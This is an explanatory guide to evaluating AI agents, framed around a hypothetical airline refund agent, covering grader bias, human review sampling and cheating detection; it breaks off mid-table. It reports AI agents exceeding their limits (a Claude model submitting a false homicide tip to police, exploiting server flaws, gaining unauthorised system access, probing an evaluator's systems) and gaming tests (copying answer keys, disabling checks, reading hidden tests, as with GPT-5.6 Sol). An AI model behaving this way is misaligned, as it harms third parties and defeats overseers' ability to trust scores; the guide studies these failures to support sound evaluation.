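The split rubric is a weighted hierarchy for HarmBench and PERSUADE and a list of items for the other two. Giving the model the experts' rubric unchanged was best or close to best on all four. It reduced the error by 9 points on TwistDNA and by up to 25 points on HarmBench compared with weaker graders.

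Dev and colleagues think the tuned instructions failed because the software tuned them on artificial examples that didn't resemble the real material. That supports tuning on real runs with real labels. On TwistDNA, four of the five models had exactly the same error after tuning, 18.8%, as would happen if they had all started giving every run the same score. If so, a grader could get an average error under 19% while ignoring what the agent did. The airline should therefore be wary of average error for the same reason it should be wary of raw agreement.

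A model wrote the hierarchies that did badly, and the software set their weights using the artificial examples, so these results may not contradict the advice to give a grader one narrow question at a time. Going through the experts' list one item at a time reduced the error on BioTAQ for three of the five models, including both small GPT models. The airline's conditions are closer to that list, because its clerks wrote them themselves. The airline could test both arrangements on its tuning runs in an afternoon.

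RAND also ran a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with little biology training each graded all 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1 was closer to the experts than these graders were, by about 3 points on the essays and 1.5 points on biology, though the biology difference could be chance. The pilot was too small to detect effects of this size reliably. Grading 47 essays cost about $300 with a person and $0.19 with the model.

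Dev and colleagues therefore recommend using model graders to replace or supplement non-experts. They don't claim that a model can replace the experts, whose scores were the standard throughout. This is a reason for the airline to spend its money on its own clerks rather than on outside raters who don't know refunds.

### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on the work of 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. For a public set of 220 tasks, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Comparisons took over an hour on average. The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

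Each verdict is scored 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and the professionals, and 70.8% among the professionals themselves.

The five-point gap understates how far the grader falls short of the professionals, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from 50%, the professionals gained about 21 points and the automated grader about 16, or roughly a quarter less. The professionals' 70.8% also shows that their verdicts are only a rough guide to the right answer, which limits how precisely those verdicts can be used to check any grader.

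The average also leaves out 12 tasks that the grader couldn't assess reliably, for example because they needed internet access or a programming language it couldn't run. More worryingly, the grader agreed less with professionals on the work of OpenAI's own capable models. The professionals may not have been fully blind to which model produced the work, since OpenAI's models overused dashes and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend expert comparison and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute. Newer graders may well do better, but each would need the same comparison with professionals to show it.

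### Length, order and family

A grader that is equally lenient with every run does little harm once the airline has corrected the score, but one whose leniency depends on how a run is written, or on which model wrote it, can change which agent looks better.

Researchers used to worry that model graders prefer long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders, with a maximum of 0.010 for GPT-4o-mini. However, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested the same model on pairs of answers with equal content, one of which had an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added no information. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with the extra clause every time. It marked down obvious padding, so its bias is toward apparent substance, which a correlation with length can miss. The strongest models in that study were close to neutral.

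The direction of the bias also varies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama favoured expanded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, the grader chose the longer answer in 68.7% of the pairs that people considered tied but it didn't. That share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. An airline that serves customers in several languages should count the grader's errors in each language separately. It can also have the grader score a few runs twice, once with a confident paragraph that says nothing new added to the agent's explanation.

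Order matters when a grader compares two answers side by side, such as those from an old and a new version of the airline's agent. In *PRIMEAPE*, graders favoured the answer shown first on every criterion. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, gave graders from four families of openly available models the same pairs in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts flipped, though those models are fairly old. Norman and colleagues measured how far the rate at which each grader chose the first answer was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also among the most consistent graders when it judged the same pair again, so repeating a test won't reveal this bias.

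Grading each pair in both orders and counting a flipped verdict as a tie cancels the grader's preference for one position, but it discards whatever the grader noticed about those pairs. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11 points on deliberately misleading examples. The airline mostly grades one run at a time against written conditions, which avoids the problem.

A model grader can favour outputs from its own family even when it scores them against written criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions that a program could check, such as whether a text avoided commas or code passed a test. Some graders were over 50% more likely to pass an output on a criterion it had failed when the output was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so on code, but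 its error rate there was low, as it was correct about 97% of the time. On medical conversations, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Combining graders from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

A grader's bias toward its own family's answers is hard to measure, because those answers may simply be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the support each family's answers got from its own graders with the support they got from other graders. Qwen graders gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support and the other graders gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, the weakest family, although a Yi grader appears unbiased if one only compares its support for Yi with its support for the others. All four families showed some favouritism, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Graders seem to give more support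 to text that is easy for them to predict. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability is the cause.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found favouritism in GPT and Claude models but not in Llama or Mistral models. In the medical conversations, Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than others'. The airline should choose a grader from a different family than its agent's model where it can, but it still needs labelled runs from each agent it compares.

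### Whether occasional review is enough

Once a grader agrees well with people, teams often reduce human review to occasional checks. According to Anthropic's guide, the video-editing company Descript moved from manual grading to model graders with "periodic human calibration". For research agents, whose work is more open to interpretation, the guide says graders should be "frequently calibrated". Neither phrase specifies how many runs the airline should read or how often.

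Suppose the airline's clerks read 20 random runs a month. One month, a new version of the agent starts to explain its mistakes more persuasively, and the share of failed runs that the grader catches falls from 60% to 30%. The agent still succeeds on 70% of refunds, but the grader now passes 89% of runs instead of 80%. If the airline subtracts the old ten-point excess, it gets 79% and wrongly concludes that the agent has improved by nine points.

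The clerks would probably not notice the change, because their agreement with the grader falls from 86% to 77%, or from about three disagreements in 20 runs to about five. If the airline investigates whenever there are six or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of ordinary months and catch this change only about 30% of the time. With 200 runs and a similar false alarm rate, it would catch the change about 95% of the time.

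A check that needs no new human work can detect changes in the grader itself. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and having the grader rescore them at intervals. Since the items and labels never change, any shift in the scores must come from the grader, for example because the company that supplies the model has updated it. But this check would miss the persuasive agent, because the old runs don't contain its new explanations. *PromptOps* similarly notes that a grader can lose agreement with people because the cases have changed, even if the grader has not.

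Occasional review is therefore enough only while little changes. If the airline freezes the agent, the grader and the policy, 20 runs a month will add up to 200 in ten months, and the fixed set will show if the grader changes during that time. If the airline updates the agent every few weeks, it needs a fresh labelled sample for each version before comparing their scores. When it can't get one, it should follow *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which advises not reporting a success rate when the evidence for the calibration is weak.

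The amount of human review needed also depends on what the grader is judging. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that in retail conversations a simple correction brought several quality scores close to human ones, but the safety scores were among those that diverged most and still needed human review. A correction also applies only to the average. The model passed 1,600 of the airline's 2,000 unread runs. At the rate in the table, about 240 of those 1,600 are bad refunds, and the airline can't identify them from the true success rate of 70%.

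## Choosing which runs people read

About 240 of the 1,600 runs that the model grader passed contain bad refunds, and finding them means reading transcripts. Reading all 1,600 at 20 minutes each would take a clerk more than 500 hours, so the airline has to choose which ones clerks read. That choice affects which mistakes the clerks find and what they can conclude about the runs they don't read.

### Six ways to choose

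| Clerks read | They tend to find | They tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | Every kind of failure, in proportion to how common it is | Rare failures, unless the sample is large |
| A fixed number from each category | Problems with group bookings, a new fare or one language | Problems in categories nobody thought to define |
| Runs where the model grader has low confidence | Unclear policies and ambiguous conversations | Mistakes the grader makes confidently |
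| Runs where two graders disagree | Faults in one of the graders or in the answer key | Mistakes the graders share |
| Runs that could do the most harm | Expensive or irreversible mistakes | Small mistakes, and harm nobody foresaw |
| Runs that customers complain about | Failures that no criterion covers | Mistakes that customers like or never notice |

Sampling by category matters most when some categories are small. If group bookings make up 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 contains two on average, and about 13% of such samples contain none. The airline would learn much more about group bookings by reading 20 of those conversations a month.

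Low confidence helps identify runs for people to read only if the grader tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Im's grader was rarely unsure when it was wrong about forbidden changes. Disagreement between two similar models has the same weakness, so comparing a model's grade with a database check is more useful.

The airline can easily select runs by severity, since the database already records the amount of each refund and whether the agent cancelled a booking. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as severe.

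Complaints are more likely to reveal errors that hurt customers than errors that benefit them. A customer who is owed $240 and doesn't get it will probably write in, but one who receives $240 by mistake probably won't. Complaints can also come late. Refunds take five to seven business days, so a customer whose refund was never sent has no reason to complain for at least a week.

Suppose the agent refunds $90 to a customer whose insurance didn't cover her reason for cancelling. The model grader is confident, the answer key contains the same error, the amount is small and the customer is happy. A clerk would see this run only if it were picked at random or happened to be in a category chosen for review. Each batch should therefore include some randomly chosen passes, however good the other signals are. Randomly chosen fails are useful too, but developers usually look into failures anyway, while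 nobody has an obvious reason to open a run that passed.

Clerks shouldn't know why they received a particular run. If they know that one run came from the complaints queue and another from the confident passes, they will probably look harder for mistakes in the first.

### Weighting what the clerks find

Clerks can't estimate the agent's success rate by counting the good runs in a batch that overrepresents some kinds of run. Suppose the model grader passes 900 of 1,000 runs. Clerks read 50 random passes and find that the agent actually failed in five of them. They also read 50 random fails and find that the agent actually succeeded in ten.

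So 90% of the passes and 20% of the fails are good runs. The airline applies each rate to the whole group:

(900 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.20) / 1,000 = (810 + 20) / 1,000 = 83%

Two shortcuts give very different answers:

- **Pooling the 100 runs without weights.** The clerks judged 45 passes and 10 fails to be good, which suggests a success rate of 55%. This is far too low, because fails make up half of what the clerks read but only a tenth of all runs.
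- **Reading only the fails.** The airline would add 20 rescued runs to the 900 passes and report 92%. This is too high, because it assumes that every pass is correct.

A team can easily make the 92% mistake in good faith, because investigating each failure and correcting the unfair ones is careful work that raises the score. But on these figures, about 170 of the agent's runs were bad, and 90 of those were marked as passes. A team that read only the failures would miss more than half of the bad runs.

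Weights also work when there are many groups with different sampling rates. Each run's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. Clerks read one in 18 passes and one in two fails, so each pass they read stands for 18 runs and each fail stands for two. The 45 good passes and 10 good fails therefore again represent 810 + 20 = 830 good runs. As with the calibration sample, this is valid only if the runs clerks read are a random sample of each group.

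If the airline mainly wants the success rate, the clerks' time is better spent reading more passes than fails. With an even split, the 83% estimate has a standard error of about four points, nearly all of it from the passes, because the 50 passes the clerks read represent all 900. Reading 90 passes and 10 fails would take just as long and reduce the standard error to about three points. The even split is better for studying the grader's unfair failures, because ten fails would show very little about them.

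### When clerks find nothing wrong

Suppose clerks read 300 random runs and find no case of the agent cancelling without consent. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A rate of about 1% is therefore still plausible. After n random runs with no violations, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is about 3/n, or about 6% for 50 runs.

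At 10,000 conversations a month, a 1% violation rate would mean 100 customers losing bookings they hadn't agreed to cancel. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, clerks would have to read 3,000 random runs without finding a violation, which would take 1,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every violation. If they notice only 70%, the limit after reading 300 runs and finding no violations is about 1.4%.

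Random reading is therefore a poor way to rule out rare disasters. The airline should instead have code search every run for the dangerous action, such as a cancellation with no customer message between the agent's list and the tool call. Clerks can then read every run the code flags. They still need the random sample to look for violations the code misses.

### Reviewing live conversations

Once the agent serves real customers, there is no answer key and the clerks can't read everything. The airline can combine several of the methods. Suppose it handles 10,000 conversations in a month and puts each one in the first group that fits:

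| Group | Conversations | Clerks read | Bad runs they find | Estimated bad runs in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $500 | 200 | All 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Model fails it or is less than 90% confident | 800 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 180 | 9 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 580 | 59 | 620 |

The estimated failure rate is 6.2%. The doubtful group has the highest rate of mistakes, at 20%, so it is the best place to look for examples to fix. But almost three-quarters of the estimated bad runs are in the group that raised no concerns. Without the 180 random runs, the airline would know of about 170 bad runs and believe its failure rate was 1.7%.

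The estimate for the largest group is based on nine bad runs, so the true number could plausibly be between about 200 and 840. That range is wide, but it still shows that the confident passes need attention.

Doubtful cases can also go to a clerk before the agent acts. A clerk who reviews a mistaken $900 refund the next morning can record the error, but the payment may already have gone out. If the agent waits for approval, the clerk can stop the refund. Requiring approval makes the customer wait and takes a clerk's time for each case, so it suits large or irreversible actions better than ordinary ones.

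### How companies combine the methods

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) examines how organisations evaluate agents they have put to use. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. The main results cover 86 agents from the survey that were in production or a pilot.

Respondents could skip any question, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used model graders and 42% used rule-based checks. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% used both model graders and human review.

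The 74% comes from 31 answers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The respondents may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them through their own networks and events for agent developers. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but the question allowed several answers, so it can't show which method respondents relied on most.

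The survey's definition of human review is also broad, including users who check an agent's answer and engineers who approve a proposed action, as well as experts who grade finished work. Among the agents surveyed, 68% took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An airline agent that pays refunds by itself gets much less of this everyday checking, so it needs more deliberate review.

The interviews are more useful for designing a process. Every interviewed team that used model graders also had people review some of the output. The grader gave each response a confidence score, experts reviewed the low-confidence responses, and the team also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of the paper's two examples is an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The paper doesn't report how large the random samples were or how many mistakes reviewers found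 in each group. It shows that working teams consider the combination practical, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

The insurance team also learned about some mistakes only from their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Better sampling can't solve this problem, because an expert who reads such a case on the day may have no way of knowing how it will end. The airline could deal with this by revisiting a few random conversations a month later to check whether the refund arrived and whether the customer had to call again.

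### Watching for drift

The airline's failure rate may rise even if neither the agent nor the grader changes. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of simple refunds and 60% of group bookings. If group bookings grow from 10% to 30% of conversations, the overall success rate falls from 87% to 81%. An engineer who saw only the total might waste time looking for a fault in the latest update. With a random sample from each category, the airline can see that both rates are unchanged.

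A company whose agent issues refunds should also track figures that take no extra work to collect, such as the share of conversations that end in a refund, the average refund amount, and the share that the grader marks as doubtful. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to read more runs, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong, since a winter storm would also raise the number of refunds.

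Changing the underlying model is a reason to read more runs, even when the new model is stronger. Pan and colleagues found that upgrades can break an agent's workflow, because teams have fitted the instructions, scaffold and tests to the old model's behaviour. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones. The airline could send a small share of customers to the new version and have clerks read random conversations from both versions in the same week.

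### Turning failures into tests

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Teams that did build test sets often started with questions that had agreed answers, then added real interactions after experts had reviewed them.

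The airline could do the same with the failures its clerks find. Suppose one passenger in a group of six asks to drop out and the agent cancels the whole booking. To make this into a test, the team would:

1. Copy the booking as it stood before the conversation, with invented names and payment details.
2. Write an instruction for the simulated customer that contains the same request.
3. Have a clerk specify the correct outcome, in which one passenger leaves and the other five keep their seats.
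4. Check that a correct run passes and that the original mistake fails.
5. Add a similar task in which the whole group really does want to cancel.

The last step catches an agent that never cancels a group booking. The team should also write a few variations and hide some from the developers, since a fix for this exact wording may not work on the next group.

A test set built this way soon fills up with unusual cases. It is good for checking that old mistakes haven't returned, but its pass rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent succeeds with ordinary customers. An agent could score 60% on these tests and 95% on live conversations. The airline should report the two figures separately and keep using the random sample to estimate the success rate on live conversations.

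### How soon people should read

Good sampling is of limited use if nobody reads the runs for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes the company's Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

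In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the site had no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

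Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs and stops the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

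According to Novaknown, Anthropic had started reviewing old transcripts in July, beginning with cybersecurity tests and leaving the transcripts it considered lower-risk until last. That order was sensible because models had broken into real companies' systems during the cybersecurity tests, which is much worse than sending a false tip that ends up in a spam folder. But a category's expected risk is only a guess until somebody has read some of its transcripts. Reading a small random sample from every category in the first week would have checked the guess, although it could easily have missed a single false tip. A program that listed every form the model submitted would have been more likely to find it.

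Slow review can also let a mistake repeat. Novaknown cites reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had read the May run within a few weeks, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

An earlier search at the company went wrong in a different way, by leaving out relevant transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The omitted batch came from tests that also had internet access, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. No sampling method can find a run that is missing from the pool, so the airline can check for gaps by comparing the number of stored transcripts with the number of conversations its booking system recorded.

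Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. People would have needed about three million hours to review them at 20 minutes each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic was not looking for every milder mistake, and it found the police tip later that month.

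Some actions need a faster response than a human reader can give. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier probably wouldn't have stopped the police tip, because that test was supposed to use the internet. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

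The airline can set its deadlines by how long it has to undo a mistake:

| Run | Deadline for a clerk |
|---|---|
| Refund above $500 | Before the agent pays |
| Cancellation where consent is doubtful | The same day, while the seat may still be free |
| Ordinary refunds in the random sample | Two business days, while the airline may still be able to stop the payment |
| Conversations chosen only to check tone | The end of the month |

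It needs a separate deadline for telling the people affected. Anthropic said it informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review, nine days after it found the tip. A short first notice doesn't have to wait for a full explanation. If the agent has cancelled the wrong booking, the customer needs to know before she travels to the airport, even if the engineers don't yet know why.

Meeting the deadlines also requires enough readers. Suppose 30 runs a day need review and one clerk can read 24 in an eight-hour day. The backlog grows by six runs a day, and after 20 working days it contains 120 runs, or five days' work. If the clerk always takes the most serious run first, they may never get to the low-risk ones. The airline can hire another clerk or flag fewer runs, but either way it should set aside part of each day for the random sample and give that sample its own deadline.

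## Finding runs that cheat and deciding how to score them

A *cheating run* gets its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task as intended. Suppose a developer leaves the answer key in a folder that the airline's agent can open during testing. The agent finds the $240 figure there and refunds that amount without reading the booking. The final database is correct, and the conversation may read well too, but the score is no evidence of how the agent would treat a real customer.

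### Cheating, unexpected solutions and faulty tests

| What happened in the run | What it is | What the airline should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies the refund amount from the answer key | Cheating | Apply its rule for cheating runs |
| The customer has lost her booking reference, so the agent finds the booking by flight number | Unexpected but legitimate | Pass the run |
| The agent refuses a refund, as the policy requires, but the answer key expects one | Error in the test | Correct the key and regrade every agent |

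Reviewers can ask whether the same steps would work with a real customer, when there is no answer key. This rules out copying the key but not searching by flight number. The cabin-upgrade loophole would also work with real customers, so only the airline can say whether its policy allows it.

Evaluators define cheating differently. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines it without reference to the agent's motives. In CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it actually works, in a way that invalidates the measurement. The review's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent matters, even if the agent broke no written rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating by the agent's conduct. Its July 2026 *Cheating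 behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted any out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent took as a shortcut, including failed attempts. CAISI reports only successful cheating, so the two bodies' rates are not directly comparable.

A single run can also involve both a faulty test and cheating. AISI accidentally set up an impossible cybersecurity task. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually tried to get into AISI's evaluation system from outside, which set off a security alert. The fault was AISI's, but the airline would still want to know that an agent reacts this way when it can't solve a task.

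### From a flag to a ruling

Cheating may be too rare for a random sample to catch, so the search starts with software that reads every transcript. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such scanners, has a model read a transcript, give its reasoning and estimate the probability that the user would want the run flagged. The airline then chooses how high that probability must be before a person reviews the run.

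CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a scanner that flags too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover cases the scanner missed. For example, the scanner could flag every successful run that differs from the expected solution. CAISI's scanners became more reliable when given the intended solution, whether the run had passed, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes also using keyword searches and flags from people.

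People then have to confirm the flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. It does this separately for each detector and test environment, because different models use different parts of the scoring scale. A 5% error rate sounds low, but suppose the airline has 1,000 runs and the agent cheated in 20 of them. A scanner that catches 80% of the cheating would flag:

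- 0.80 × 20 = 16 cheating runs
- 0.05 × 980 = 49 honest runs

Only about a quarter of the 65 flagged runs involve cheating. If the airline failed all 65 automatically, it could wrongly lower the agent's success rate by almost five points. Reading all 65 runs would take about 22 hours at 20 minutes each. CAISI has its scanners identify suspicious messages by number, which should shorten the reading considerably.

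At METR, several people check the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. At Anthropic, people also read every run that got the maximum score, flagged or not, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Once people have confirmed a case, the airline should write a ruling clear enough for a stranger to decide the next case. It might read: "Taking the refund amount from test files is cheating, even if the amount is correct, but finding a booking by flight number is not." The people who write the ruling shouldn't know which agent was involved, since they may be more forgiving of their own. CAISI found that runs on which its scanners disagreed were good places to look for unclear rules. CAISI also keeps people's verdicts so that it can test later versions of the scanner against them.

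The last step is to apply the ruling to every agent's runs, including old ones and those the scanner did not flag. Outsiders can do this too if the transcripts are public. Users of the coding benchmark SWE-benchVerified, for example, discovered that agents could find later versions of the code, then went back through the published runs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

### What CAISI found in its own tests

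CAISI built a scanner and searched the transcripts of its past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman report these results, all of which are minimums:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Disabled checks | 0.2% |
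| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the target instead of using the flaw in question | 4.8% |

CAISI calls the first two kinds *solution contamination*, because the agent gets hold of the answer, and the other two *grader gaming*, because the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The percentages are small, but they are of all runs, so cheating can make up a larger share of the runs that pass. If an agent passed 20% of its CVE-Bench runs, and 4.8% of all its runs passed by cheating, then cheating would account for about a quarter of its score.

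CAISI published these figures in late 2025, and they are a poor guide to newer agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a June 2026 audit by the coding company Cursor. Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. Evaluators therefore can't assume the problem is too small to matter, although the two figures don't show how fast cheating has grown, because the benchmark, agent and auditor all differ from CAISI's.

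CAISI's other recommendations are about preventing cheating. It now runs coding tests without internet access. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because people doing this work also need to look things up. It also advises evaluators to protect the files used for scoring, remove leaked answers and add checks that the agent doesn't know about.

The instructions should state all the rules the evaluator will enforce, and no others. CAISI's old CVE-Bench instructions prohibited looking up any further details of the security flaw, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the affected program and inspect it. The new instructions allow this but prohibit looking up analyses or ready-made attacks. Clearer rules also reduced the scanner's false alarms. CAISI suggests finding and discarding runs with violations when they are rare, and having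 a model grader automatically mark them as failures when they are common.

### Three scores from the same 100 runs

Suppose an agent has 50 honest successes, 20 cheating runs and 30 failures. Its success rate depends on what the airline does with the 20:

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 / 100 = 50% | How often does the agent do the job within the rules? |
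| Successes | 70 / 100 = 70% | How often does the agent satisfy the scoring program by any means? |
| Nothing (discarded) | 50 / 80 = 62.5% | When the agent doesn't cheat, how often does it succeed? |

The choice of scoring rule can change which agent scores higher. A second agent with 55 successes, 45 failures and no cheating scores 55% under all three rules. It beats the first agent if cheating counts as failure but loses under the other two rules, where it is at a disadvantage for not cheating.

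Discarding looks neutral, but it assumes that the agent would have done as well on the discarded runs as on the rest. Rogero's review suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, in which case the discarded runs are harder than average. Suppose half of the 100 runs are on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 45 | 0 | 5 |
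| Hard tasks | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Without the cheating runs, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy runs and 5/30, or 17%, of the hard ones. Weighting the two halves equally gives a success rate of 53%, so most of the gain from 50% to 62.5% came from dropping hard runs.

None of the three scores shows how often the agent could do the job if it had no way to cheat. If its other 80 runs stayed the same, that rate would be between 50% and 70%. The airline can measure it by closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks for every agent.

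For a release decision, the airline should count cheating runs as failures and report their number next to the score. It also needs a rule for runs where the agent tries to cheat and fails. If the agent looks for the answer key, doesn't find it and then handles the refund correctly, the airline can record the refund as evidence of ability and the search as evidence of bad conduct, rather than combine them into one verdict.

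### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the choice of how to score cheating runs changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR was measuring the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent works, since agents usually work several times faster than people.

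METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages their successful times. Then it runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, it is 1/2.

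A few long tasks can change the horizon h a great deal. For example, a hypothetical agent might succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. If cheating counts as failure, a curve through those two points gives a horizon of 8.5 hours. The horizon would be 16 hours if METR discarded the cheating runs. If METR counted them as successes, it would be about 50 hours, which is three times as long as any task the agent attempted.

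Sol's results followed the same pattern:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. In one task, Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that described the expected answer.

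METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, is far longer than the tasks in the set. METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3 hours is the most cautious figure for what Sol did within the rules, but even its interval extends well past 16 hours. It may also understate what the model can do, which matters when the purpose is to find out whether a model is dangerous, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

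The ranking was just as unstable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible use of the remaining evidence, but it means that an outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own results.

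OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the model's unedited reasoning. It also supplied a setup guide for its Codex software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

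Time horizons have other, smaller uncertainties. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time barely changed. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

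### Whether telling an agent not to cheat works

METR believes that the scaffold's instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Rogero reproduces a test from 2025 in which METR tried several wordings:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
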